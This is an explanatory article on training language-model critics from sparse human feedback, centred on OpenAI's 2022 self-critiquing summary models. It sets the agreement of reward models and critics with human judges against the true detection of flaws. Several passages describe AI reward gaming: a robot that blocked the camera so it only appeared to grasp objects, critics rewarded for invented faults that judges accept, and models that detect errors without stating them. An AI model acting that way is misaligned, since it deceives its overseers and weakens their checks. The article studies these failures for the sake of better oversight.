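# Training Language-Model Critics to Agree with Sparse Human Feedback

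## What a critic task is, and why agreement differs from detection

A critic is a machine-learning model that assesses the output of another model, or its own. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write more summaries, legal explanations and computer code than people could read, so developers use critics to do part of the checking. They also use critics in training, where the assessments determine which kinds of output a model will produce more often. To make a critic, developers usually collect human judgements on a small share of cases and tune a language model until its judgements match. A critic can match those judgements very well and still miss errors, because the people missed them too.

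Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a twelve-page lease and asks how to end it early, and the chatbot replies that two months' notice is enough. Answering the question, which here includes the lease and the tenant's request, is the base task. The critic task is to assess the answer, given both the question and the answer. A critic might write that the answer leaves out a fee of one month's rent in clause 14. A written statement of a particular flaw, like this one, is called a critique. The critic might instead return only a verdict, which could be the word "flawed", a score, or a choice between two answers.

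In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) named the tasks that surround a base task. At OpenAI, they trained language models to write summaries and do these surrounding tasks, so a single model can learn them all together.

| Task | Goes in | Comes out | With the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | question | answer | "Two months' notice is enough." |
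| Critiqueability | question, answer | yes or no | Yes, the answer contains a flaw. |
| Critique | question, answer | written critique | "The answer leaves out the fee in clause 14." |
| Helpfulness | question, answer, critique | yes or no | Yes, the critique is valid and useful. |

People can do all of this themselves, but slowly. To confirm that the chatbot left something out, a person has to read the lease, and by then they could have answered the tenant directly. Even for a fairly short text, judging a summary takes a person about ten minutes, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). Nobody reliably spots every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay, however much time they have.

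Developers therefore work with sparse human feedback, meaning human judgements on only a small share of the outputs used in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software to play video games and control simulated robots, which takes hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Having a person score all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive". Instead, they asked people to choose between pairs of clips, each a second or two long, covering less than 1% of the software's behaviour. They then fitted a model to those choices to score the rest. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 such choices. Making those choices took one person under an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

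### Training on human judgements

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Developers take a model that has already learned to continue text from a vast collection of documents and adjust its internal numbers to make the text in the examples more probable. For a base task, an example is a question with a good answer. For a critic task, it is a question, an answer and a critique written by a person, and the training makes only the critique more probable. Learning by imitation limits how good the critic can become. Saunders and colleagues, who used only this training method, remark that their model is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeller would have written.

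Writing examples is laborious, and people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could have written neither. A reward model exploits this. It is a model that predicts human ratings, and its predictions then serve as the training signal for another model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the best-known early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. They showed labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a single number r, and the difference between two numbers becomes a predicted probability:

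P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices the labellers made. The resulting reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models matched the labellers about as often as the labellers matched each other. The formula does not take into account whether the preferred answers were correct.

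In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from the reward model. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the model. Scoring even one answer per prompt by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken more than 5,000 hours. The algorithm also penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point, to guard against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

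That three-step recipe is now mostly of historical interest in its pure form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that Lambert still updates, describes how leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers reward the model for passing the check. They still use RLHF for qualities that are hard to specify, where the reward remains, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

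A reward model is a simple critic that takes a question and an answer and returns a verdict without giving a reason. Developers also prompt ordinary language models to act as judges, often instructing them to explain the verdict before giving it. A critic that writes critiques goes further in explaining its verdict, and a person can check the critique.

### What a person can label

When labels are scarce, it matters what people label. The obvious choice is the answer itself. A labeller reads the lease and the chatbot's reply and marks the reply flawed or sound, which requires searching for a flaw without knowing whether there is one. Saunders and colleagues collected these labels indirectly, by asking labellers to write critiques and recording an answer as sound if and only if the labeller wrote none. A "sound" label in such a dataset therefore means that one person looked for flaws and found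 none.

A labeller can instead judge a critique. If the critique is that the answer omits the fee in clause 14, the labeller checks clause 14 and confirms or rejects that one claim, without having to search for the problem. The result is a helpfulness label, a person's judgement that the critique is valid and useful.

The third possibility is to rank several critiques of the same answer. A ranking can place a valid critique of the fee in the lease answer above an equally valid one about a misspelt word, whereas a yes/no label treats them alike. But people often disagree about rankings. For *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students gave their preferences between critiques, and between revised answers, on 200 cases. Any two of them agreed about the revised answers 73.5% to 79.5% of the time, but about the critiques only 58.5% to 63% of the time.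 For summaries, however, Saunders and colleagues found agreement of around 75% on both critiques and answers. The 2025 figures come from only three raters and from cases that ranged over dialogue, mathematics and code, so the amount of disagreement probably depends on the task. Still, rankings of critiques are likely to be noisy training labels.

### Matching the judge and matching the truth

Write x for the question, y for the answer and c(x, y) for the critic's verdict. Let h(x, y) be the verdict of the human judge, and v(x, y) the true verdict. A developer could then pursue either of these objectives:

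| | Match the judge | Match the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise P[c(x, y) = h(x, y)] | maximise P[c(x, y) = v(x, y)] |
| Labels it requires | the judge's verdicts | ground truth: correct verdicts, fixed independently of the judge whose labels train the critic |
| What to measure | agreement | detection, together with false alarms |

Agreement is how often the critic's verdict matches the human one. Detection is how often the critic finds real flaws, whether or not a person would have noticed them. Detection has to be measured alongside false alarms, since a critic that faults every answer finds every flaw. The two objectives differ because human judges make mistakes, and human labels record only the judge's verdict, h, not whether the flaw is real.

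In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 answers to questions about leases are flawed and 700 are sound. A judge working unaided catches 180 of the flawed answers and wrongly faults 35 of the sound ones. That 60% detection rate is not especially low. When Saunders and colleagues tested people on summaries with deliberately planted flaws, unaided labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time. The example compares how three critics would score on these answers.

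| Critic | Agreement with the judge | Detection | Sound answers wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judge exactly | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Detects perfectly | 84.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Calls every answer sound | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect detector disagrees with the judge 155 times, over the 120 flaws that the judge missed and the 35 sound answers that the judge faulted. The detector is right every time, but each disagreement lowers its agreement score. A developer who picks the critic with the highest agreement will pick the one that copies the judge. The bottom row is perhaps more worrying, because a critic that never finds a flaw scores only six points below the perfect detector.

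Even when labels are sparse, the copy usually agrees with the judge more often than the detector does. On a random sample of 20 labelled answers, the copy agrees with the judge on all 20. The detector does so with probability 0.845^20, or about 3%, so the copy has higher agreement in the other 97% of samples. The detector's chance of a tie approaches zero as the sample grows.

More labels help a critic detect flaws when the judge's errors are random, but not when the judge consistently misses the same kind of flaw. Suppose a careless judge has a 60% chance of labelling any flawed answer "flawed" and a 5% chance of giving any sound answer that label. Given enough labels, a critic that can distinguish the two kinds of answer at all will score flawed answers near 60% and sound ones near 5%, and any cut-off between those scores separates flawed answers from sound ones. But if the judge never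 reads the annex at the back of a lease, answers that omit the fees listed there will always be labelled "sound", and more labels will only make the critic more confident that those answers are sound.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless human error by assuming a 10% chance that the judge responds at random. Saunders and colleagues consider it a more serious threat to their own measurements when labellers miss flaws "in systematic ways". OpenAI reports an earlier example of systematic error, in which people judged videos of a robot being trained to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Anyone watching from that angle was likely to make the same mistake, so adding more judges would not have corrected it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let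 the judges estimate depth.

### Labelling critiques instead of answers

A critique can help a judge see a problem, roughly as the white lines did. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a security hole that is common in computer code but that no human has yet discovered. Labellers will mark programs with the hole as safe, so training on their labels will never steer a model away from it. But a critique that points to the exact line might well let a person confirm the problem. A helpfulness label can then reward a critic for finding a flaw that the labeller would have missed alone. This works only if the critic can explain the flaw and the person can verify it, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some flaws may not meet these conditions.

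It raises the further difficulty that a labeller may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one. The invented example shows why this ability matters. Suppose the judge now labels critiques of the same 1,000 answers, confirming 90% of true critiques and accepting 20% of false ones, and the critic's reward is the number of acceptances. A critic that complains only where the unaided judge would have complained writes 180 true critiques and 35 false ones, and gets 162 + 7 = 169 acceptances. The perfect detector writes 300 true critiques and gets 270. Copying the judge no longer gets the highest reward, because a critic that finds the 120 flaws the judge had overlooked gets 108 acceptances for them.

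But a third critic scores higher than the detector. It finds all 300 flaws and also invents a fault for each of the 700 sound answers. The judge accepts 140 of these, which brings the total to 410. This critic's detection is 100%, but it is useless to the tenant because it faults every answer. The labels therefore reward a critic for false complaints as well as for finding missed flaws.

The obvious fix is to penalise the critic for each rejected critique. If an acceptance earns one point and a rejection loses a quarter of a point, an invented critique that the judge accepts 20% of the time earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 on average. With any larger penalty, inventing critiques loses points on average. But a large penalty also leaves some real flaws unreported. If a rejection loses a full point, a critic that is unsure whether a flaw is real does better to stay silent unless the chance that it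 is real exceeds about 43%. The 20% acceptance rate may also rise, because reinforcement learning favours whichever inventions the judge accepts. If the judge came to accept half of them, the penalty would have to exceed a full point. To set the penalty, a developer needs to know how often the judge accepts invented faults. The acceptances alone don't show this, so someone has to know, independently of the judge, which faults were invented.

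## OpenAI's 2022 summary critics: design and results

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues published the first full design of paired base and critic tasks, in which they trained language models to summarise texts and to criticise the summaries. Those models are several generations old, and developers now train critics with stronger methods. But the team released its datasets and also tested its critics on flaws that people had planted, so the results help show whether critics detect flaws as well as whether they agree with human feedback.

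### Six tasks on one story

The base task was topic-based summarisation, or summarising one aspect of a text instead of the whole. OpenAI's hourly contractors read short stories, Wikipedia articles and news pages, most of them under 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words). They wrote one to eight questions about each text and answered them in a paragraph or less. They usually included one question that the text did not cover, for which the right answer was a blank.

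One of the texts is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. It ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", which identify him as a character from the video game Minecraft. The question is where the story takes place. The table shows this question in all six tasks, including the two refinement tasks, in which the model rewrites an answer to improve it.

| Task | Goes in | Comes out |
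|---|---|---|
| Base task | question | A medieval kingdom, with a good and active king and a child as narrator |
| Critiqueability | question, answer | Yes |
| Critique | question, answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Helpfulness | question, answer, critique | Yes |
| Conditional refinement | question, answer, critique | The same answer, with the kingdom now "in the video game Minecraft" |
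| Direct refinement | question, answer | The same answer, with a new last sentence: "The setting is in a video game." |

Conditional refinement differs from direct refinement in giving the model a critique to work from, so comparing them shows how much the critique adds beyond a second attempt. In this case it added little, since the model found the missing fact either way. Both rewritten answers still describe the king and the narrator, which the question did not ask about. A critique may be helpful and still not mention other flaws, including worse ones.

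### Three rounds of labels

Most of these tasks take a model's output as input, so the team collected its data in rounds. In the first round, labellers wrote questions and answers, and the team trained a model on them. That model then answered questions, and in the second round labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7. They wrote a critique of each flaw, starting with the worst, and graded its severity on a four-step scale from minor to critical. Any rating below 7 required at least one critique. For part of the data, they also rewrote the answer after each critique, improving it step by step. In the third round, a model trained on all of this data wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and labellers marked which were helpful.

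For topic-based summaries, this produced 6,235 training examples of the base task, 15,277 critiques, 14,323 refinements, 31,279 critiqueability labels and 41,724 helpfulness labels. The counts differ partly because some labels take less work than others. Accepting or rejecting a finished critique is quicker than writing one. Critiqueability labels were a by-product of the rewrites, since the team counted the last version in each chain as sound and every earlier version as flawed. A weakness of the refinement examples is that they all start from critiques written by people, whereas in the later tests the model had to work from its own.

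For the two yes/no tasks, the team did not simply let the model write "Yes" or "No". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the team turned two of those probabilities into a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Scores can rank several critiques even when the model would answer "Yes" for all of them. The team needed this ranking because the critic always produced a critique, even of a perfect answer. It did so because every critique in its training data followed a "Yes" to the question of whether the answer had any flaws. The critiqueability score can determine whether to ask for a critique at all, and the helpfulness score can filter out bad critiques afterwards.

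Published samples show how the helpfulness score compared with a labeller's judgments. One answer described Noël Oakeshott's family without naming her four children. Critiques about the missing names scored about 0.94, and the labeller marked them helpful. A vague complaint about "inaccurate information" scored 0.35, and the labeller rejected it. But the labeller also rejected a critique that scored 0.83, which pointed out that the answer left out her father's opposition to her marriage. That seems relevant to a question about her family, so the labeller may have been wrong, but training treats the label as correct.

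### Why one model learned everything

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on all the tasks so that the critic would be as capable as the model it criticised. A weaker critic could miss subtle mistakes in a stronger model's answers. The team expected the jointly trained critic to have access to any mistake that the base model "knows about". On summaries, however, they measured a gap between noticing a flaw and stating it. A model that criticises itself may also repeat its own misunderstandings.

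The critic learned only by imitating people, without reinforcement learning, so it was never rewarded for getting a labeller to agree. Its results therefore come from a different setup than the lease example, where the invented critic faulted every answer because doing so won acceptances. The closest the team came to such a reward was sampling several critiques and keeping the one with the highest helpfulness score, which favours whatever labellers tend to accept. OpenAI later rewarded a critic directly for high human ratings when it trained CriticGPT.

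### Giving the critiques to people

The main experiment tested whether the critiques helped people judge summaries. Labellers received a question, an answer and a passage longer than those in the training data, and wrote as many different critiques of the answer as they could. Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and the same person wrote the other two, one in good faith and one meant to mislead, with a flaw intended to be hard to spot. Six labellers worked on each question, two per answer, one with the critiques and one without. None had seen the passage before.

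Assisted labellers saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, ranked by helpfulness score and with the scores shown. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. They found about 50% more critiques than unassisted labellers. On answers the model had written, assisted labellers found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

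The help took little extra time. In an earlier trial, labellers found an average of 0.74 critiques per answer in 6.27 minutes without help, 1.06 with four suggestions, and 1.31 in 6.26 minutes with eight. Most of the additional flaws in the main experiment were minor, and most were omissions, but labellers with help also found more major and critical flaws.

The averages may make the ratings look more reliable than they are. In one published sample, soldiers take away a girl's father, but in the misleading summary they take her mother. The aided labeller adopted the model's correction and marked the error as critical, but still rated the summary 7 out of 7, the score for a perfect one.

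### Checking against planted flaws

The rise from 54% to 78% has two possible explanations. Labellers may have overlooked real flaws until the critic pointed them out, or they may have accepted invalid criticisms because seeing eight plausible ones together made it easy to believe that something was wrong. The number of accepted critiques would rise in either case.

The misleading answers gave the team a way to tell the difference. Whoever wrote such an answer also wrote down its planted flaw, then checked whether the other labellers had found it and judged whether each of their other critiques was valid. Saunders and colleagues reported these results, with standard errors where they gave them:

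| On misleading answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid critiques that were also new | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The difference of 18 percentage points on planted flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, a labeller summarised the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and planted a false reference to judges. The unaided labeller criticised two omissions but missed the false reference, while the aided labeller adopted a model critique that identified it.

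This check rules out that the extra critiques were mostly false ones that labellers had wrongly accepted. The figures in the table imply about 0.85 critiques per answer without help and 1.35 with it. If all the additional critiques had been invalid, the valid share would have fallen from 73% to about 46%. The share barely changed, and roughly two thirds of the additional critiques were valid. The last row is much weaker evidence, because the difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error.

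Invalid critiques also became more common, rising by the same arithmetic from about 0.23 per answer without help to 0.39 with it. The check covered only answers that contained a planted flaw, so it did not measure how often the help led people to fault a sound answer, which is the false-alarm rate that a developer would want to know. Even with help, labellers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. For example, one summary listed some duties of the Isle of Man Treasury without mentioning that it had many more. Neither the aided nor the unaided labeller caught the omission, and the aided one adopted an unrelated critique that the model had scored at only 0.04 for helpfulness.

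More recent experiments suggest that the benefit depends heavily on what people see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to fact-check AI-written sentences and compared their verdicts with high-quality reference labels. On the sentences where an AI checker was least confident, showing people its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When they also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on sentences the checker got wrong. Once the raters had practice, the evidence no longer helped measurably, and the full display, including the checker's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

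Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* when they showed people a model's two most likely answers to hard questions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when they were wrong. The 2022 critiques are not quite comparable, because a critique names a specific fault that a reader can check. But the labellers also saw a score beside each critique, much like the confidence figures that encouraged over-reliance in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, and the 2022 experiment did not test the critiques without the score.

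### What changed with model size

As models improve, the flaws in their answers may become harder to find, but the models also become better critics. How well they criticise their own answers depends on which ability improves faster. Saunders and colleagues tested this with five models of different capability, each criticising its own summaries. Labellers found no flaws in over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. The strongest model's flawed summaries were also harder for any given critic to fault. Yet labellers rated larger models' self-critiques as helpful more often, even among only those summaries in which people had found a flaw. The best model's critiques were still substantially less helpful than human-written ones.

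A summary critique counted as "helpful" if a labeller accepted it, so the trend could partly reflect critiques becoming more persuasive. The team therefore repeated the test on four artificial tasks where a program could check whether a critique was right: adding six-digit numbers, sorting words alphabetically, satisfying a logical formula and answering reading-comprehension questions. Larger models generally criticised their own answers better on these tasks too, but the trend was less consistent. The team saw no strong reason to regard the trend as fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

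Later studies using problems with known correct answers support some of these findings. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As in the 2022 study, errors by stronger models were harder to detect. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at judging solutions, but this depended on the difficulty of the problem. Extra ability made little difference to judging on easy problems. Judging improved with ability on medium problems, and on the hardest ones it improved only once a model's ability passed a threshold.

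*Hard2Verify* (2025) applied a similar test to leading models of that year, which checked their own proofs of olympiad-level problems line by line. Human annotators had marked which steps were correct. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would score only the share that was right, so a higher score required catching real errors. Many weaker models approved nearly every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors in its own proofs less often than in other models' proofs, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may have been subtler.

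### Using critiques to rewrite answers

A critique that identifies a real problem should help a model fix it. To test this, the team had the model criticise its own summary and use the critique to rewrite it. In some runs, they sampled up to eight critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score (best-of-N selection). The model kept its original summary if the critiqueability score favoured it, so it did not have to change a good one. People then compared the result with the original.

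Rewriting improved the larger models' summaries and did little or nothing for the smaller ones. Rewriting from a critique appeared to work better than rewriting without one, but only when the team had selected the critique from several, and the results were noisy. Paul Christiano, who was first author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences and had previously worked with the team, noted that people preferred the rewritten summaries only about 60% of the time. He thought the advantage too small to be decisive evidence that the critiques were good. One sample shows why a preference for the rewritten summary can be hard to interpret. The original summary named the teams in a cricket tournament, and the selected critique was that it should also name the winner. The rewritten version added that Sri Lanka had won, but the model had produced exactly the same text without any critique.

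Sampling eight critiques and rewriting from the best one takes much more computation than writing a single summary. With roughly the same amount, a developer could sample eight new summaries and keep the one with the lowest critiqueability score. Saunders and colleagues found the two approaches about equally good. Producing eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the best seemed stronger and possibly beat rewriting from critiques. So the experiment shows that large models can use a good critique, but not that writing critiques is the best use of the computation.

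The same question remains open for newer models, and the results depend on how researchers count compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted every token that small models generated on mathematics problems, including their critiques. It compared methods in which a model criticises and rewrites its own work with a baseline that used the same number of tokens for independent attempts and took the most common answer. The self-criticism methods did worse than the baseline at every model size tested. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the significant losses ranged from 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points.

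By contrast, *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of attempts instead of the number of tokens. The researchers took eight attempts at each problem, put each through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then took a majority vote. On one set of competition problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.0% to 81.6%, but each refined attempt required 13 calls to the model, compared with one for an ordinary attempt. Rewriting without the critique still reached 80.4%, so more than half the gain did not depend on criticism. These models were not specially trained as critics, and voting suits mathematics better than it suits summaries. Still, both studies support the 2022 caution about compute.

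Critiques could still be useful for oversight even if they are an inefficient way to improve summaries. A critique directs a person's attention to one particular claim, whereas eight new summaries give them eight more texts to check against the passage.

### Judging without an answer key

The team acknowledged that some critiques were fairly unimportant or nit-picky. In one sample, the summary described a politician's views on human rights and misspelt "principles" as "principals". Every distinct critique was about that word, and the labeller marked three of the five as helpful. Those labels were correct by the definition of helpfulness, but none of the critiques addressed whether the summary described the politician's views accurately. Labellers had graded the severity of flaws while writing critiques, but the helpfulness score did not predict severity.

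Labellers also agreed on only about 75% of comparisons, for critiques as well as answers. If one item in each pair really is better and each labeller independently picks it with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.75 when p is about 0.85, which would be respectable accuracy. But labellers who tend to overlook the same flaws could agree just as often and be right much less often, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate they were.

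The team lacked ground truth, because topic-based summaries offer no robust way to establish it. Reasonable readers can differ, for example, on whether a summary of a cricket tournament should name the winner. The planted flaws provided known errors, but only of the kinds that people thought to plant. The team also warned that labellers might have misjudged answers by trusting the model's summaries too much. In addition, people can judge a summary fairly easily, which leaves little room for assistance to improve their judgments. On harder material, assistance might be more useful, or the critiques might become too difficult for people to check.

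Before settling on critique-finding, the team tried using critiques to help labellers choose the better of two answers, the judgement that reward models learn from. The team took the combined opinion of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people improved a single labeller's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and not statistically significant. The standard was also a flawed way to test critiques, because if a critique revealed an error that all five people had missed, a labeller who acted on it would have counted as wrong. The team dropped the approach because it took far more labelling to detect any effect.

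Christiano would have found the clearest evidence in a test of that kind, where careful readers of the full text judged whether help made people's evaluations faster and more accurate. Without one, he considered the planted flaws the cleanest test in the paper. He thought the paper was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output on a realistic task, but he found the help modest and was not yet convinced by the case for using it in practice. He expected that researchers could soon get a much clearer result.

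## Do critics state the flaws they notice, and are critiques easier to judge?

Using critiques to oversee a model assumes that a critic can state the flaws it detects and that people find a critique easier to judge than the answer. The first assumption fails if the critic gives the chatbot's lease answer a high critiqueability score but writes only about a misspelt word, so the tenant still doesn't learn about the fee in clause 14. The second fails if the critique names the fee but confirming it takes as long as reading the whole lease. Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between detecting and stating flaws in 2022, and researchers have since tested both assumptions on newer models.

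### Detecting a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues compared the two abilities on one scale by using each to choose between two answers to the same question, then checking how good the chosen answers were.

| Measure | How it picks an answer | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Takes one answer at random | Average quality of the model's answers |
| Discriminator | Takes the answer with the lower critiqueability score | How well the model tells better answers from worse ones |
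| Critique | The model criticises each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins | How well the model can explain what is wrong |

If selecting with the discriminator gives better answers than selecting with the critiques, the model probably detects some flaws that its critiques leave out. The two answers being compared respond to the same question, because otherwise a score could look accurate just by reflecting how hard each question is.

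One way to grade the choices is by win rate, or how often people prefer the chosen answer to a random one from the same model. Even a perfect chooser cannot win every time. Say it always picks the best of N answers, and the random answer comes from the same N. With probability 1/N, the random answer is the chosen one, which counts as half a win. Otherwise the chosen answer wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

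(1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2N)

For best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 75%. Choosing blindly gives 50%, which leaves a range of 25 percentage points for differences between measures. The range is narrower when answers are either right or wrong. If the model is right with probability p, a perfect choice between two answers raises accuracy by p(1 − p), which is at most 25 points. The win rate rises by half as much, to at most 62.5%.

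Choosing by either the discriminator or the critiques beat choosing at random, except on tasks the model could not do at all. The discriminator did better on summaries and 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula), while the critiques did better on six-digit addition and RACE (reading-comprehension questions). On summaries, the discriminator's lead stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shifted towards the critiques as models grew, but on RACE it shifted towards the discriminator. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect larger models to start explaining everything they detect.

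The comparison also favours the critiques, because a critic can make a complaint it has little confidence in and the person checking it will reject it if it is wrong. The discriminator's score gets no such correction. In the addition task, for example, the critic names a digit and says what it should be, and a program standing in for the person confirms or rejects the claim. The critiques' win on addition therefore doesn't show that the model could explain more than it could detect. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the result would reverse if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this. They did regard the outside check as a real advantage of keeping a person involved.

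On summaries, the critiques did worse than the discriminator despite this extra help, which makes the result more telling. They still seemed to do worse when people read eight critiques of each answer instead of one. But some of the discriminator's lead may come from clues that would be useless in a critique. For instance, it might recognise a labeller's writing style and predict a flaw because that labeller tends to write flawed summaries.

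Another result suggests that critiques become less reliable when a developer uses them to choose from a larger pool of summaries. Picking the best of four summaries by critique severity worked better than picking the best of two, but picking the best of eight possibly worked worse than picking the best of four. The data are noisy but fit the pattern expected from over-optimisation, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad summary whose flaws the critic cannot explain.

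### What happens to flaws the critic cannot explain

In an appendix marked "highly speculative", Saunders and colleagues describe how flaws that a critic cannot explain would matter in training. They imagine a task where people can judge answers only with the help of critiques. A developer rewards the base model for answers in which these assisted people find no flaw. When the critic explains a flaw, the answer loses reward, so that kind of flaw becomes rarer. When the critic cannot explain it, the flawed answer gets the same reward as a sound one. If such flawed answers are easier to produce, training will move the model towards them, and people will mistake its flawed answers for good ones even with a critic's help.

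The paper's minimum goal is a critic that explains flaws at least as well as the base model avoids them. Its more ambitious goal is a critic that can explain every flaw the discriminator detects.

Saunders and colleagues give two reasons to train critics instead of rewarding the base model with the discriminator's score, even though the discriminator was better on summaries and using its score might seem simpler. First, a discriminator learns from labels on answers, so it could not learn to flag the undiscovered security hole described earlier, whereas a critic trained on helpfulness labels might. Correct labels on the code would be better, they add, but nobody can supply them. Second, on tasks whose results take years to appear, developers will be tempted to train a discriminator on some convenient substitute for the truth, with little insight into how the discriminator will behave elsewhere.

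"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" tests a small version of debate, called two-step debate. One model answers, a critic objects, and the judge accepts the answer unless the objection is helpful. The test used pairs of honest and misleading summaries like those in the main experiment, so the correct choice was known without anyone having to spot the flaw. The direct method chose the summary with the lower critiqueability score. The debate method sampled N critiques of each summary and chose the summary whose highest helpfulness score was lower.

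The debate method improved as N grew, but it never matched the direct method and appeared to level off below it. The simplest form of debate would therefore probably work less well for summaries than ordinary training on labelled answers. This result may not apply to debate more broadly, for two reasons. Helpfulness scores don't account for how serious a flaw is, so a misspelling in the honest summary could count as much as an invented fact in the misleading one. Labellers' mistakes on summaries may also be mostly careless, and such mistakes average out with enough labels. Critiques should help most where people are consistently misled, and these summaries were perhaps too easy for that to happen.

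### How much newer models leave unsaid

More recent studies look inside the model for signs that it detected flaws it didn't state. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity while it reads or writes. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random flawed case higher than a random sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier result was wrong. A probe detected the corrupted problems with an AUROC above 0.98, and it also worked on types of error absent from its training data. Yet in standard mode, none of the 258 answers from each model expressed doubt, and in reasoning mode only 1–2% did. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar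 contrast in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the models' stated confidence was uninformative.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that these models detect errors and leave them unstated. The probe in the arithmetic study could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong. When Goel and colleagues had the model recompute the wrong value, the probe fired much less often, but accuracy hardly improved. They claim only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, four attempts to correct answers with the signal also failed. These models were also not trained as critics. A critic might learn to put such a signal into words, or the signal might be too vague to indicate more than that something is wrong.

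In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, near the start of a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the error through their reasoning and then gave the correct final answer 55% to 78% of the time. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Hiding the question, so that the models could not solve it afresh, did not remove the effect.

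Qwen3-4B behaved differently, openly recovering from the error in 42.7% of the grade-school cases and 81.9% of harder competition problems. The rate of silent correction therefore varies between reasoning models. Silent correction also nearly disappeared when the models made their own mistakes, with a correct answer following faulty reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases. Planted errors therefore seem to exaggerate how often a model silently detects errors in ordinary use.

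Sometimes a model fails to mention a flaw because nobody asked. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested models on questions with false premises. The models generally pointed out few of these premises unprompted, with OpenAI's o4-mini doing so only 4% of the time, but they did so much more often when told to check for errors. This explanation matters less for a dedicated critic, which is always told to look for flaws.

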